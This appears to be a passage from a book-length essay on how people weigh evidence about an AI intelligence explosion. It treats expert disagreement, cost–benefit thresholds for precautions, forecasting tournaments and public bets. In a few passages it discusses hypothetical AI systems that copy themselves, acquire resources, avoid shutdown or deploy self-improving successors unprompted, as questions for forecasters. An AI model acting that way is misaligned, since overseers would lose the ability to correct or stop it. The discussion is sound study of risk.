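Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, once made the opposite guess about experts who stay silent. Donors kept asking about the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organization (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). In a post by GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI brought enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. In an exchange published by GiveWell (2011), the institute's supporter Jaan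 Tallinn quoted a Google AI developer who had told colleagues to listen to Yudkowsky, but Karnofsky wanted more than that endorsement.

In 2012, Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made three objections to the institute's plan to design a superintelligent AI with safe goals:

- Even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design, he put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.
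- The institute overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool, which works out the best route and displays it. An agent would act on its conclusions, which is more dangerous.
- The plan assumed a very specific future. He thought it more than 90 percent likely that the institute's distinction between safe and unsafe goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

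He also had doubts about the people. In his view, they had few impressive endorsements, avoided tests of their abilities, and seemed to believe without good evidence that they were unusually rational. When others rejected their arguments, they often seemed to blame the others' inferior rationality. This last charge is the most serious on the list for a community with unusual premises, because its members can give that explanation however good the objection is, as with Martin's second message.

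Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or had never been clearly answered in writing by the institute. In a longer reply, he said that the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He also argued that the case for its work did not depend on a sudden intelligence explosion, but only on the weaker premise that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they might not do what people want, and that research could improve the odds of a good outcome. Yudkowsky replied to the point about tools by arguing that a system that only gives advice must still select its advice by some criterion, and that choosing a safe criterion takes the same expertise as designing a safe agent. He also listed many AI researchers and writers who had thought about the problem without concluding that tools were the obvious solution.

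In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) said that he now took the risk much more seriously. The full account is in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the funder he had gone on to lead. In 2012 he had assumed that any important topic has experts. Since none endorsed the institute, he reasoned, they presumably had strong counterarguments that they hadn't bothered to publish.

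Karnofsky began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the topic or afraid of looking unserious, but didn't seem to have definite objections. He thought *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, made much the same case as the institute, but more clearly. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan the book, but it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem with AI's values. Many of the book's points were apparently new to people in the field, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools against it. He concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise".

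He was right to stop treating the silence as a refutation, but this alone should only have returned him to his earlier estimate. Suppose he had started at 10 percent and had thought silence five times as likely if the institute was wrong. The silence would then have lowered his estimate to about 2 percent. If the experts had never considered the question, they would have been silent in either case, and he should have gone back to 10 percent. He needed positive reasons to go higher, and he had some, including the weakness of the published criticisms and the progress of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools.

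His change of mind also concerned the danger from AI with the wrong goals. Believers in an intelligence explosion shouldn't cite this change of mind as an endorsement of the singularity hypothesis.

Afterwards, Karnofsky gave more weight to ideas that were popular among effective altruists, partly because they had worried about AI early. The main weakness of this appeal to insiders' track record is that their biggest success is the claim in dispute, and Karnofsky admitted that the matter was "far from a settled case". He also credited the community with favouring other causes, such as farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, that his own team later found outstanding. But his team judged those causes by its own criteria, whereas the astronomers of 1919 could test their claim against photographs. People who notice an important topic early can also forecast it badly. Yudkowsky took AI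 seriously long before most people did, but in 2008 he expected programmers to write it by hand.

Karnofsky shared a house with someone well connected in the community, so a sceptic might suspect that he simply absorbed his new friends' views, but he considered his social circle a minor influence. He had also complained in 2012 about the lack of impressive endorsements, so he was applying a standard he had already published when Russell's agreement helped to change his mind. He wrote that readers who still held his old view weren't necessarily unreasonable.

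### Which experts to believe

Philosophers have studied Karnofsky's problem, which is a common one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between rival experts: the quality of their arguments, the number of other experts who agree with them, others' ratings of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. Karnofsky used most of these. Such evidence works less well for claims about a singularity. Nobody has a record of predicting one, and counting the experts who agree requires deciding who is an expert. Judging the arguments requires some of the expert knowledge that a novice lacks.

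Even members of the same profession may not share the same premises. Fisher and Severini divide the disputants into "transformationalists", who expect advanced AI to remake society, and sceptics. They trace the split to beliefs about history and technological change more than to technical facts. The two camps disagree about whether non-biological intelligence is possible and people could recognize it, how long a stretch of history a forecaster should use, and whether innovations will keep outpacing bottlenecks.

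Their best example is the long quarrel between Kurzweil and Modis. Much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book came from Modis's research. Modis expects many of Kurzweil's trends to level off, and Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long that will take. An engineer who knew everything about present-day chips couldn't settle that. Modis's premise needs support as much as Kurzweil's does. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 percent, but about 92 percent of Americans now use the internet. (Modis had said that the forecast was only notional.)

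Politicians can easily miss divisions among experts. In 2023 many prominent AI researchers signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited it as a warning from "scientists and experts". Fisher and Severini object that he presented one camp's view as the whole field's. The experts disagreed about the danger and about the prior question of whether AI would transform society at all.

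Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that their three questions are beyond scientific proof. A singularity requires machines that can do research, whether or not people call them intelligent, and people can test for that ability. The question about bottlenecks is partly about returns to research and the need for computing power, which economists have started to measure. If extra researchers turned out to be useless without extra experiments, an explosion in software alone would be very unlikely, whatever one's view of history. Technical evidence can therefore rule out some answers, even though technical experts can't supply all the premises.

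Fisher and Severini partly blame universities. Historians and social scientists often dismissed questions about the very long run, especially those from the technology industry, so enthusiasts developed their own methods and vocabulary with little academic criticism. That fits what Karnofsky found when he looked for experts. Fisher and Severini want more historians, philosophers and political theorists to take part. They would be most useful on the premises they know something about. Engineers can judge whether machines are likely to be able to do the work, economists what would follow if they did, and historians whether earlier trends are a fair comparison. A forecaster who combines their answers should show how, since none of them is an expert on the whole argument.

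## Evidence for believing and evidence for acting

Evidence that is too weak to justify believing a claim can still justify a precaution, depending on how burdensome the precaution is and what it would prevent. Homeowners buy fire insurance without believing their houses will burn down. Similarly, a government might prepare for an intelligence explosion that most of its advisers don't expect.

### The cost of each mistake

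The philosopher Richard Rudner gave a classic argument for letting the stakes affect the standard of evidence in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one might be wrong. Rudner argued that how sure they need to be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". They need to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because a mistake about the drug could kill people. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that their bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever put the question that way.

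Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Heather Douglas later extended the idea to choices that researchers make during a study, such as whether to count a borderline growth in a rat's liver as cancer. METR faced a similar choice when its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration came out at 1.9 or 1.4, depending on which developers it included. An analyst who thinks false reassurance is worse than a false alarm has a reason to stress the higher number.

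Some philosophers objected that scientists only need to report probabilities and can let others decide what to do. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this probability is correct, which again requires deciding how much evidence is enough. That's true, but it still helps to separate estimating probabilities from deciding what to do. If an analyst raises an estimate because a disaster would be terrible, and a minister then demands little evidence for the same reason, the stakes are counted twice. If the analyst instead gives a range and states its assumptions, people with different values can all use it.

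### A threshold for action

Suppose a precaution costs C and would fully prevent a harm that would cause a loss of L. If the harm has probability p, the precaution prevents an average loss of pL. It is worth taking if pL is greater than C, which means

p > C/L.

With a cost of 1 and a loss of 200, the threshold is 0.5 percent.

Here p is the probability of the harm, not of a singularity. If someone gives an intelligence explosion a 5 percent chance and thinks it would have a one in five chance of causing the harm, p is 1 percent.

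Few precautions work perfectly. If a precaution removes only a fraction e of the risk, the threshold rises to C/(eL). In the table, the loss is still 200.

| Share of the risk removed | Threshold at a cost of 1 | Threshold at a cost of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 0.5% | 10% |
| Half | 1% | 20% |
| A tenth | 5% | 100% |
| A hundredth | 50% | Never worth it |

So supporters of a precaution need some reason to think that it would work.

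The probability of harm may itself be a guess. Suppose someone thinks it is probably 0.1 percent, but sees one chance in ten that their whole picture of AI is wrong and the true figure is 6 percent. The average is 0.69 percent, so they should pay 1 for full protection even though their best guess is far below the threshold. If they see only one chance in fifty that they are wrong, the average drops to about 0.22 percent and they shouldn't pay. The decision then depends on how likely they think they are to be wrong, which is the number they are least able to justify.

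Finding out more can be very valuable in this situation. Taking the precaution regardless costs them 1. If a study could first establish which figure is right, they would take the precaution one time in ten and accept an average loss of 0.2 each of the other nine times, for an average cost of 0.28. The study is therefore worth up to 0.72, provided it finishes before the harm occurs.

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, doubts that the answers will come soon enough, and gives about a 50 percent chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone. Other people would guess 1 percent. Both guesses are above the threshold of 0.5 percent, so both justify the precaution. But the difference matters a great deal for a precaution that costs 20 and removes half of the risk, so people who disagree about the danger should expect to disagree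 mostly about expensive measures.

### From "if" to "then"

*If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) criticises arguments that move from a bare possibility to a demand on people's attention. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science, was writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement. His examples include the claim that if machines ever connect directly to brains, they will threaten privacy. Such a claim introduces a development as merely possible in the "if" clause and makes it seem inevitable by the "then" clause. Nordmann considers ethical concern a scarce resource that people shouldn't waste on incredible futures. He contrasts this with global warming, where people first established that the trend was real or at least highly plausible and then looked for ways to slow it.

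One of Nordmann's cases is a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. Users could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and the draft minutes suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, the interfaces might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that picking out letters by concentrating hard was not the start of any trend toward transmitting thoughts. In 2023, two American teams used implants to turn paralysed people's attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The extrapolation was too optimistic, but its subject deserved some attention.

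Nordmann also accuses Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rests on a "big assumption that could well turn out to be false", so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann is right that uncertainty alone doesn't make something likely, but Bostrom was asking people to consider a possibility, which takes little effort.

Nordmann applied the criticism to the singularity in *Singular Simplicity* (2008), complaining that it distracted people from the problems of technologies already in use. His test allows people to discuss a future scenario if it underlies research that someone is currently funding. The singularity does better on this test now than it did in 2008. AI companies are already automating parts of their own research, so self-improving AI passes.

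The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the issue of speculation is a distraction. She argued that if ethicists avoided unlikely scenarios, scientific progress would lack guidance and some of the most important ethical projects would be ruled out. She thinks people should concentrate on whatever would do the most good, which sometimes means preparing for a very unlikely disaster.

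The threshold rule can accommodate both if C includes what the money or attention would have achieved elsewhere. Suppose an hour of a regulator's time costs 1 in wages but would have prevented a loss of 3 if spent on a present problem. C is then 3, and the threshold for a loss of 200 rises from 0.5 to 1.5 percent. The scarcity Nordmann describes is a good reason to raise the threshold, but not to ignore every speculative claim.

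### Pascal's mugging

Roache's position has its own difficulty, which Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging in 2007. An unarmed stranger asks you for $5 and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if you refuse. You are almost certain that the stranger is lying. But if the threatened loss is worth 10³⁰ dollars, the threshold for paying is a 5 in 10³⁰ chance that the threat is real, and hardly anyone could justify a lower estimate. If you could, the stranger could lower the threshold by threatening a larger loss.

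One reply is that the threat should become less believable as the number grows, since a liar can name a huge number as easily as a small one. Another is to cap how bad any outcome can be rated. People could also ignore all probabilities below some cutoff, but the cutoff would be arbitrary, and a serious risk could be ignored if someone divided it into enough small ones. Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution.

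People routinely insure against events with less than a 1 percent chance of happening, so a 1 percent chance of disaster can be a reasonable basis for taking precautions. The problem known as Pascal's mugging arises when an argument multiplies a tiny probability by a vast number of future lives. If humanity's future could contain 10¹⁶ people, a donation with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving that future would save 10,000 lives on average. No study could distinguish a one-in-a-trillion chance from a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, or even show that the donation wouldn't make things worse. One useful check is to repeat the calculation counting only people alive today.

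### Where donors' money went

Thorstad says that the singularity hypothesis, through the effective altruism movement, helped shift donations from causes such as global health to preventing catastrophes from self-improving AI. If the hypothesis is as poorly supported as he thinks, many people may have died as a result.

Suppose a health charity can save a life for $5,000. A billion dollars then saves 200,000 people, or one in every 40,000 of the 8 billion alive. To do as well, a billion dollars spent on AI safety has to lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 40,000, counting only people now alive. If that probability is 0.5 percent, the money has to remove one two-hundredth of the risk.

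That might be achievable, so weak support for the singularity hypothesis doesn't by itself show that the donors were wrong. But besides a reason to worry, they needed a reason to think their money would reduce the risk by that much. Thorstad's argument is strongest here, given his worry that today's safety techniques will become obsolete. He adds that if the threat is distant, people could leave it to later generations, who will know more, have more money and perhaps have less extreme poverty to deal with. This is a good argument for waiting if the danger is fifty years away, but a bad one if it could arrive within a few years, as some of the field's best-known researchers now warn.

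### The September 2026 warning

On 28 September 2026, 22 authors published a paper arguing that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity, and quotes their main reason for urgency: "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close."

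GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper, reports that AI did 26 percent of research and development work at Anthropic with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier. The paper puts returns to research, r, at about 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI, according to 董's Chinese news report, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. If AI took over all the research and returns stayed similar, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

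The paper's claim depends on two large "ifs", and the researchers keep them. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that they consider an explosion far from certain and list possible obstacles, including limited computing power and slow training runs. But the article first says that self-improving models "will" create an explosion. The slide Nordmann described therefore occurred in the reporting, not in the paper.

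The claim about the window matters because it is a reason not to wait for proof. It needs its own support, though, since anyone raising an alarm can say it will soon be too late. The paper's estimate suggests a short window, but one that leaves some time to act, because the tenfold speed-up would build over many months. Governments could use those months only if they knew the speed-up had begun.

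The warning's least demanding proposals are therefore its best supported. These are auditors inside AI companies and regular reports on how much research AI does and how fast models improve. They would help governments decide whether to take more demanding measures, though they wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion themselves. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, noted in January 2026 that evidence about the automation of AI research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

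The warning also proposes building the ability to shut down dangerous research. Suppose a shutdown would cost 10 and fully prevent a loss of 200. Ordering one today would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were above 5 percent. But if preparing for a shutdown costs only 0.5, and the government would pay the other 10 only if the danger appeared, preparing is worthwhile once the chance exceeds about 0.26 percent. False alarms and missed signs would raise that threshold. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes similar reasoning in a paper by the research organisation RAND, which argues that the United States should spend money now to keep its options open because nobody knows how AI will develop.

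A speed limit on AI capabilities or a treaty to slow development would need stronger evidence. The warning itself predicts that faster progress will bring scientific and industrial breakthroughs, so a needless delay could sacrifice large benefits. It also states that the mere prospect of a decisive lead in AI could provoke international conflict. A government that takes an intelligence explosion seriously might therefore decide to race toward one, and a precaution that encourages this could increase the risk.

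### Sceptics without a knockdown argument

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams doubts that self-improvement will soon produce superintelligence and quickly transform the world. But he knows of no conclusive argument against it, so he thinks that sceptics have to allow that it might happen, and that this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

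The lack of a knockdown argument against a singularity isn't enough reason to act, because nobody has one against Pascal's mugger either. Sceptics who give the scenario one chance in a billion could admit that they might be wrong and still reasonably do nothing. Williams needs a probability that is large enough to matter, and his better arguments address this. He points out that in 2022, a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI won one in July 2025. One miss proves little, since about one in 43 events given a 2.3 percent chance should happen even if the forecasters are perfectly calibrated. But together with METR's finding that AI is already speeding up AI research, the miss makes a probability far below 1 percent hard to defend.

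Williams also argues that the best sceptical arguments concern only how fast and how far AI will go, not its direction. Sceptics who accept this still have reason to want auditors and emergency plans, which would be useful even if change came slowly. They may also have less reason to oppose a speed limit than they think. If progress is as gradual as they expect, a generous limit would never slow it and would require little beyond enforcement. Their remaining risk is that a government would set the limit too low and slow ordinary research.

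## How disagreements over standards are settled

Sceptics and believers can support the same auditors and emergency plans and still disagree about whether a singularity is likely. To settle that, they first need to know what kind of disagreement they have. Some disputes are about facts, such as how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic. Others are partly about the meaning of a word, as when people argued over whether an intelligence explosion lasting a few days could be "prolonged". People who agree on the facts and the words can still disagree about how much evidence is enough.

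Measurements and definitions, which can settle disputes about facts and meaning, don't help much when one person thinks a careful theoretical argument justifies a high probability and another won't accept one until machines have done something alarming.

A dispute about standards of evidence can easily be mistaken for a dispute about AI. If one person gives an intelligence explosion a 2 percent chance and another gives it 40 percent, they may have read the same papers and disagree about what such papers can establish. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises of arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Standards of evidence don't fit neatly into any of those groups.

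### Deep disagreement

Argument may be unable to settle some disputes. *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin, 2005; first published in 1985) begins with arguments that work. Two shoppers can argue about whether to buy the fish or the ice cream last because both want the fish fresh and the ice cream frozen. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can check a record book. But someone who distrusts record books in general has rejected the only procedure that could settle the question.

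The philosopher Robert Fogelin called a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between framework propositions, the background commitments that determine what counts as a reason. A deep disagreement continues even after both sides have answered the ordinary criticisms and agreed on the facts. Heat or stubbornness alone doesn't make a dispute deep, even if it never ends. In the dispute over racial quotas, one of Fogelin's examples, opponents assumed that only individuals have moral claims, while supporters assumed that groups have them too, and neither side could prove its assumption with statistics. Fogelin concluded that argument becomes pointless in such cases and that only persuasion is left.

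Some philosophers dispute the claim that deep disagreements can't be resolved rationally. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argued that they can, since suspending judgment may be the rational response. Larry Wright and a co-author distinguished the claim that argument can't resolve a dispute from the more radical claim that nothing rational can. For example, someone whom no argument could persuade might still reasonably change their mind after seeing what a new machine does.

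Adams (2005), in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, asked how the parties can tell that their disagreement is deep. If they decide too early that it is, they will give up on arguments that might have worked.

Fisher and Severini call the disagreements over transformative AI "deep", but they don't apply Fogelin's test. Applying it requires two groups who have heard each other's arguments at length and have said which facts would change their minds.

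### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree study a question together to find what divides them. The main question here was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse of civilization lasting at least a million years. A singularity is a different event, but many of the arguments are the same.

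Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics: nine superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and two domain experts. The other eleven were worried about AI and mostly worked on AI safety or related research. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had suggested some of them.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarize each other's views. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. The researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, usually with a deadline of 2030. Participants then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of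 the risk.

The table gives the median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Worried participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI outdoes people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
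| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups hardly converged on the main question. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public, rather than to anything a sceptic had said. Participants could summarize the other group's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main obstacle.

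The question about economic growth is the closest to a singularity claim, since an economy growing at 15 percent a year doubles in five years. The two groups' answers didn't overlap, with sceptics giving at most 11.2 percent and worried participants at least 15. Even agreement about growth wouldn't have settled the argument about danger, because ten participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference.

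### What the cruxes could settle

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 percent, and Yael put it at 22.9 percent. Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5 percent if evaluators found these abilities and fall to 19.4 percent if they didn't, while Blake's would barely change either way. The researchers assumed the finding had about a 22 percent chance, a compromise between the pair's own estimates, and calculated that the gap would shrink by roughly one percentage point on average, or about 5 percent of its size.

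This figure is so small partly for a mathematical reason. Yael gave the finding a 31.5 percent chance, so Yael's average estimate after the answer is 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4, or 22.9, the same as Yael's present estimate. The two must match, because anyone who expects the evidence to lower their estimate on average should lower it now. The gap shrinks in the calculation only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does. The answer could still matter a good deal, since it would leave them either 19 or 30 points apart.

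Another question, close to recursive self-improvement, was whether by 2030 an AI would write software that is better than itself at writing AI software, and deploy it, all without being asked. Pascal, a typical worried participant on this question, gave it a 75 percent chance, and Ash, a typical sceptic, gave it 10 percent. If it happened, Pascal's estimate of the risk would rise from 9 to 10 percent and Ash's from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. So two people could agree that a machine had started to improve itself and remain almost as far apart about where it would lead.

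Rosenberg and colleagues think differences in worldview explain part of the gap, but they don't calculate how much. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought it extraordinary that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the worried group thought it extraordinary that humans would survive alongside something smarter. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and expected the world to change slowly.

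The remaining 95 percent of the gap between Blake and Yael can't all come from different standards. A single question explains the other 5 percent, and other questions might explain more. The groups also disagreed about long-term facts that nobody can check by 2030, such as how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals.

The groups also trusted different people. If several leading AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, most of the worried participants would become much less worried, but the median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate. One sceptic explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their views was no clear reason to follow them.

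By Fogelin's test, this disagreement is only partly deep. The groups had no shared rule for choosing a reference class or deciding how far to trust a theory, but both expressed their views as probabilities, and most sceptics named facts that would change their estimates. The median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1.0 percent if evaluators found the dangerous abilities that Blake and Yael considered, compared with 0.1 percent if they didn't. This tenfold difference suggests that the sceptics' framework allows evidence to change their estimates.

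These answers may be unreliable, though, because people aren't used to predicting their own changes of mind. One question was what participants would think if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The worried group found this one of the most alarming possibilities on the list when they had about ten minutes to answer, but when they had about an hour, their median answer was that it would make a catastrophe less likely.

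### Scored forecasts

Forecasts with deadlines let people compare what each side expected with what happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025, while domain experts gave it 8.6 percent. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the experts did better on this question and on three other AI benchmarks.

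| Benchmark | Superforecasters' probability for what happened | Experts' probability | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Each ratio is a Bayes factor in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Their product is about 65, which would be strong evidence if the four results were independent. All four reflect faster progress in language models than most people expected, so they are not independent and the true combined factor is much smaller.

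The two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions with known answers. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters also did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Williams is right that the record on AI capabilities seems to favour people who expect superintelligence soon over many of their critics. But the tournament gives no general reason to prefer the long-term views of the best short-term forecasters.

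Track records are harder to score when predictions are loosely worded, because the result depends heavily on who grades them. Kurzweil judged that 86 percent of his 1999 predictions for 2009 were correct or nearly so, while volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong rated fewer than half of them true.

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026 has a better reputation. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who disagree with Kokotajlo about the future, call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They add that its predictions about AI's effects on society mostly didn't get even the direction of change right, which Kokotajlo conceded. Both results matter because claims about a singularity concern society as well as technology.

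The AI 2027 team later graded its scenario's forecasts for 2025 and found that events were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. But the team estimated that the speedup in AI research due to AI was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. An intelligence explosion depends far more on this speedup than on the average pace across all the forecasts. METR's later findings at Anthropic suggest that the speedup has since grown.

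### A bet with the conclusions written first

In early 2022, Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published competing forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave AI an 8 percent chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 percent. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote that if he lost, he would raise his probability of a hard takeoff, an abrupt jump in AI capabilities, from about 30 to 50 percent, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from about 25 to 40 percent. Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, a Bayes factor of 2, which is the ratio of 16 to 8.

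The bet was lopsided, because if AI had failed to win gold, the factor in Christiano's favour would have been only 92/84, or about 1.1. To be consistent, he would have had to lower his probability for a hard takeoff from 30 to about 28 percent. Ten such wins for a sceptic would shift the odds less than two wins for a believer.

Even this question needed clarifying. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano later said, on the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he would judge the bet by whether an AI built before 15 July could win gold at that year's contest. Google and OpenAI announced gold-level scores in July, so the difference hardly mattered, but it could have decided a closer result.

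Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about progress in AI. Both companies' systems solved the five problems that were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far too hard. This is compatible with Christiano's large update, because gold was a surprise compared with what people expected in 2022, but much of that surprise had come before the contest. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* notes that a Google system had already solved four of the six problems at the 2024 contest.

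Another person bet $500 on the same outcome, with Mowshowitz as the judge if the two sides disagreed about who had won. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the bettor answers a question from the opponent, Michael Vassar, about how winning such bets could get people to change their minds. Christiano's method is a good answer because bettors who publish in advance the probabilities they will adopt if they lose then have to adopt them or explain why not, while those who promise only money can pay and keep the same beliefs.

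### What a correct capability forecast supports

The gold medal is evidence for a singularity only to the extent that it was more likely in a world heading for one than in a world that is not. Christiano's move from 30 to 50 percent implies a Bayes factor of about 2.3 for a hard takeoff. The same factor would raise a 5 percent estimate for an intelligence explosion to about 11 percent, which is a real change but leaves most of the argument open. Solving Olympiad problems shows that AI can do a kind of difficult reasoning, but it is little evidence of whether returns to research will stay high over many cycles of improvement.

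How much a correct forecast counts also depends on which sceptic the believer is arguing with. It counts strongly against someone who said AI would never manage such mathematics. It hardly counts against Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI's effects on society will be gradual even if its abilities keep advancing quickly. They say a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, and a disappointing product shouldn't make anyone adopt it.

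This position is consistent, but it requires them to name other observations that would count against their claims, such as companies rapidly handing over whole jobs to AI. They partly accept this requirement and are building a system to warn when AI agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They say that crossing those thresholds would make their claims about slow adoption much harder to defend.

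### Common ground

Narayanan and Kapoor think that their view and AI 2027 are separate worldviews with different assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence. The AI 2027 team kept asking Narayanan and Kapoor for a concrete scenario of 2035 or 2045, but the two consider such scenarios meaningful only within the AI 2027 worldview. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, treated recursive self-improvement as a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it, because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the system, where better technical design can't remove them.

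The two sides have written a joint statement, even though their dispute looks much like deep disagreement. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both camps spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk that November, lists eleven points of agreement.

The most useful points of agreement depend on a definition of "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, including adapting to new situations, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. The definition moved their argument from the word "normal" to whether anyone will build strong AGI that soon, and whether self-improvement would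 lead there or run into a shortage of real-world data.

Both sides also want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments that can follow what AI companies are doing, and both think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Neither side has to accept the other's standard of evidence to support these proposals. A sceptic in the FRI study similarly said that a 1 percent chance of AI killing most of humanity calls for the same response as a 25 percent chance, though that argument works only for cheap measures.

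Agreement between opponents doesn't make a forecast correct, however. The Asterisk statement predicts that in early 2029 AI still won't be able to discover new science independently. Williams reports that in 2026 AI produced a computer-checked solution to one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems. The prediction already looks too cautious, although people can dispute whether mathematics counts as science and how independent the AI was. Both sides may have shared a mistaken view of how soon AI could do original research.

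### Peer review

Thorstad advises publishing in economics journals or deferring to them, which assumes that peer review can settle disputes. Referees can catch a faulty derivation or make a writer define a term. But they judge whether an argument is good enough to publish, so two papers with opposite conclusions can both pass.

Journals also have standards for evidence, such as the one that kept Kirk-Giannini and Davidson from using priors without published support. If a journal accepts only the kind of evidence one side favors, publication there can't settle whether that kind should be required.

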